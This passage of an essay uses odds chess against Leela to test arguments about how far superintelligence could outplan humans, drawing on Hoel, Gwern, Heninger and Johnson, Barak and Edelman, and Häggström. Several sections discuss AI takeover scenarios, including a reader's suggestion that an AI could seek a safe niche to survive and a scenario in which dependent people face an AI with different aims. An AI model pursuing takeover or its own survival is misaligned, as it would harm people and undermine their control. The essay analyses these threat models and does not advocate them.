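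It works less well against an opponent who leaves few chances for mistakes. In the thread about Nakamura's match, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, rated 2082 on Lichess, posted three blitz games he had played against Leela with an extra rook. He locked the pawns together and moved his king or a knight back and forth, in one case for most of a 125-move game. This gave up his winning chances, but Leela couldn't break through, and all three games were draws. People can also exploit a program's errors, as the amateurs who beat KataGo did.

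### Positions that cannot be won

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses a more extreme handicap in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. An AI a hundred times smarter than any human at every kind of problem would lose even to a weak chess player if it started with only its king and pawns. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, Hoel thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for a great human player to beat it. A single AI trying to conquer the world would be in a similar position, because humanity starts with nearly all the resources.

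Chess strongly supports the claim that some positions are lost however clever the player is. If the handicap is large enough, the opponent doesn't have to be good. A commenter on the LeelaPieceOdds data, who had played perhaps 15 normal games, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Starting with only a king and pawns would be a larger handicap, because Leela would also lack its queen and rooks.

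Odds games give much less support to Hoel's claim that small disadvantages are often enough. An extra rook is a large advantage between human players, yet strong players who have one regularly lose to Leela. People have also been poor at guessing the limit. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, since it was rated about 3500 and each pawn was worth about 200 rating points. But a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master (usually rated around 2400) to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that each point of material is worth about 70 rating points.

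The post's broader prediction, that a grandmaster should win easily with an extra queen, is probably still right for slow games. Kaufman, who was 78 at the end of 2025, usually loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz but wins when he has more time. The estimate was too low because it treated the missing queen as a fixed loss of strength, but the effect depends on the time limit and on how well the program has learned to play without a queen.

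Hoel also argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games get more complex, because numbers and resources matter more. Odds chess is evidence against this, since Leela does best when the board is crowded and its opponents do best when they exchange pieces and simplify. But both players can see the whole board, so odds chess doesn't test Hoel's point that an AI in the real world would have limited information.

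The comparison with conquering the world also assumes that the AI has to start from a hopeless position. Leela can't refuse the handicap, wait until it has a rook, or play a different game. An AI in the world might have all of these options. One of Hoel's readers suggests that it could look for a safe niche, since staying alive is much easier than conquering the world. Another thinks people might gradually hand over their decisions because the AI makes better ones, until they depend on it as they now depend on electricity. If the AI's aims then turned out to differ from theirs, people would be in the lost position. Chess can't show how likely any of this is, because the rules fix the starting position.

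### Hard problems and small advantages

Another argument for limits comes from computational complexity. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns because so many important problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, broke this kind of argument into steps, which include:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, or belong to other difficult classes.
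2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern considers each of these steps questionable or false. Theorems about complexity usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but an agent often doesn't need an exact answer or face the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the task. Engineers can put barcodes on a warehouse floor instead of building a robot that sees as well as a person.

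Gwern adds that two agents facing the same kind of problem can work at very different speeds. This reply is weaker when the problem takes exponential time. If the work doubles with each extra unit of size, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only ten units larger. The third step can therefore be correct for exact solutions.

The fourth and fifth steps fail in a contest like chess, where seeing one move further than the opponent can decide the game. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading engine in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent against Carlsen. If that were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Komodo is the stronger player even though complexity limits them both. Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that robots wouldn't need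 fast solutions to every NP problem to defeat humanity, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

Naam also applies the argument to AI systems that design better ones. Naam calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could make an equally intelligent one by copying itself. The calculation therefore can't be taken literally, although further improvements might still get steadily harder.

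A commenter on Gwern's LessWrong post objects that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard it is to find a good approximate answer in a typical case. That is a fair objection to ignoring the theory altogether. Chess is hard to solve exactly, but strong approximate play turned out to be achievable, which the theorem about large boards did not indicate.

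Chess therefore supports the claim that some problems are too large for anyone to solve exactly by known methods, but it also shows that an agent can dominate a game without solving it. From that dominance we can infer much less about tasks that require an exact answer, such as finding the key to an encrypted file or solving chess itself.

### What nobody can predict

Unlike in chess, some information is missing in most real-world situations. In *chaotic* systems, even a tiny gap soon matters because small uncertainties grow exponentially.

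Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how fast uncertainty about the ball's position grows. It grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, so an initial uncertainty the size of an atom (about 10^-10 metres) becomes more than two centimetres, about the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely allows a prediction only one bounce further ahead, and quantum physics limits how precise the measurement can be.

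Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this to superintelligence. They imagine a system with unlimited computing power that is still bound by physics. It couldn't make detailed weather forecasts far into the future, because it wouldn't have enough information about the present. They suspect that some human behaviour is unpredictable for the same reason, which might make people harder to manipulate.

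*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this kind of argument proves too much, because if chaos stopped a superintelligence from achieving its goals, it would stop humans too. That is a good reply to anyone who infers that an AI couldn't outperform people, but it doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some particular predictions are impossible.

An agent can often avoid having to make those predictions. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp where they know what it will do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* says that control usually looks like avoiding situations that demand genius. Another, in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, says that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. This is only possible when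 such plans exist, and an opponent may try to rule them out.

Odds chess supports part of this reply. Leela can't predict which mistake a particular player will make, or when, but it can estimate which positions cause people trouble and create many of them. Heninger and Johnson accept that a chaotic system's statistics can be predictable even when its details aren't, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

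Odds games leave the main argument about chaos untested. When a player makes a move Leela didn't predict, Leela still has the exact position and can start again from there. A wrong prediction about a war or an economy can leave the planner unsure even of the current situation.

### Long-term plans and open worlds

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields but to have a much smaller advantage in planning over years, because the world becomes too unpredictable. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a program or a chess game. Running a company or a country involves long-term goals, because nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until it has been carried out.

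They imagine a company run by a human with AI engineers and advisers competing with a company run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the AI company would have a decisive advantage. If they are right, an AI that tried to take over the world would face people equipped with powerful AI tools, rather than people as they are today.

They also give two reasons why success at chess may not carry over to the real world. A chess player has only a few dozen legal moves, and a program in training can return to the same position and try something else. An agent in the real world has far more choices and usually can't go back. Learning from the final result also gets harder as plans get longer. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps.

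When GPT-3 was a leading language model, Barak and Edelman wrote that learning from rewards had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now train language models to reason this way, so that claim is out of date. Their argument that feedback gets scarcer over longer periods still applies.

Their evidence about people is weaker. In Swedish army tests, doctors scored on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the heads of large companies and 0.7 for members of parliament. But companies and voters choose leaders for other qualities too, and the scores cover only the human range, so they can't show what a far more capable planner would achieve.

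Odds chess supports Barak and Edelman's point that tools are important. The people in the table all played without computer help. A beginner with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela. When both players have engines, as in correspondence chess, hardly anyone wins. In the 2022 correspondence world championship, 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were unfinished games that the organisers awarded to the opponents of a player who died during the tournament.

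These players are safe because they can consult an engine as strong as any their opponents have. Barak and Edelman need to show that a short-term tool could protect people in the same way against a long-term planner, but chess can't provide evidence of this, since they class winning a chess game as a short-term goal. It's also unclear how much the human contributes. Gwern notes that by 2018 human partners no longer added anything to the strength of chess engines, so a team of humans and AI might owe its success entirely to the AI.

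One reader objected that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind of long-term plan that could give an AI a large advantage, because the AI needs to find only one. Another pointed out that science also depends on long-term plans. For example, the mathematician Hamilton outlined an approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, without knowing whether it would work, and Perelman later turned it into a proof.

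Others think chess understates what superintelligence could do, because its rules leave little room for new ideas. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and that a superintelligence would likewise do familiar things more efficiently. Matt Clancy replies that the space of chess strategies may be too limited for radically new ideas. If AI has found more surprising strategies in Go, which is a larger game, we should expect more surprises in even more open domains. Another commenter adds the example of tic-tac-toe, where superintelligence is no advantage because people can already play perfectly.

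Clancy agrees with Barak and Edelman that the world is more open than chess, but they emphasise different effects. More options give a clever agent more ways to win, while more uncertainty makes its plans less reliable. We can't learn from chess which effect is larger, because chess has a fixed set of moves and no hidden information.

### Chess and mathematics

Mathematics is a useful comparison because it has strict rules like chess but an unlimited supply of new problems. Olle Häggström, a mathematician and Swedish national master at chess, notes in *On chess and mathematics* (2026) that both fields require people to find patterns among an enormous number of mostly irrelevant possibilities.

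In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Noga Alon, a leading expert, said that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. Over the summer, AI systems also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, about networks, and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about polynomials. Experts had missed these discoveries for decades, which fits Clancy's suggestion that superintelligence will find more in richer domains. But mathematical facts don't change while someone is working on them, so we can't infer much from these results about planning in an unpredictable world.

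Häggström is mainly interested in what happens to people when machines surpass them. Machines overtook the best human chess players nearly thirty years ago, yet chess is thriving. Players use engines to study openings and check their games, and fans still want to watch people play each other. Correspondence chess is the exception. Tournaments continue, but Häggström thinks engines have killed it in spirit.

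Häggström doubts that mathematicians will have a similar future. People play chess for its own sake, so handing the game to a machine would defeat the purpose, but society pays for mathematics mainly because it is useful. An engineer designing a bridge will have the mathematics done by a person or an AI, whichever is better and cheaper. The fact that people still enjoy chess after machines surpassed them is not evidence that anyone will keep paying people for work that machines do better.

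Some mathematicians defend their subject as an art, but Häggström thinks its audience is too small to justify much public money, since often only specialists can appreciate a beautiful new proof. Others hope to choose problems for AI systems or teach people what the systems discover. The blogger Fernando Borretti found no convincing reason why AI wouldn't become better than people at those jobs too, and Häggström thinks Borretti is probably right.
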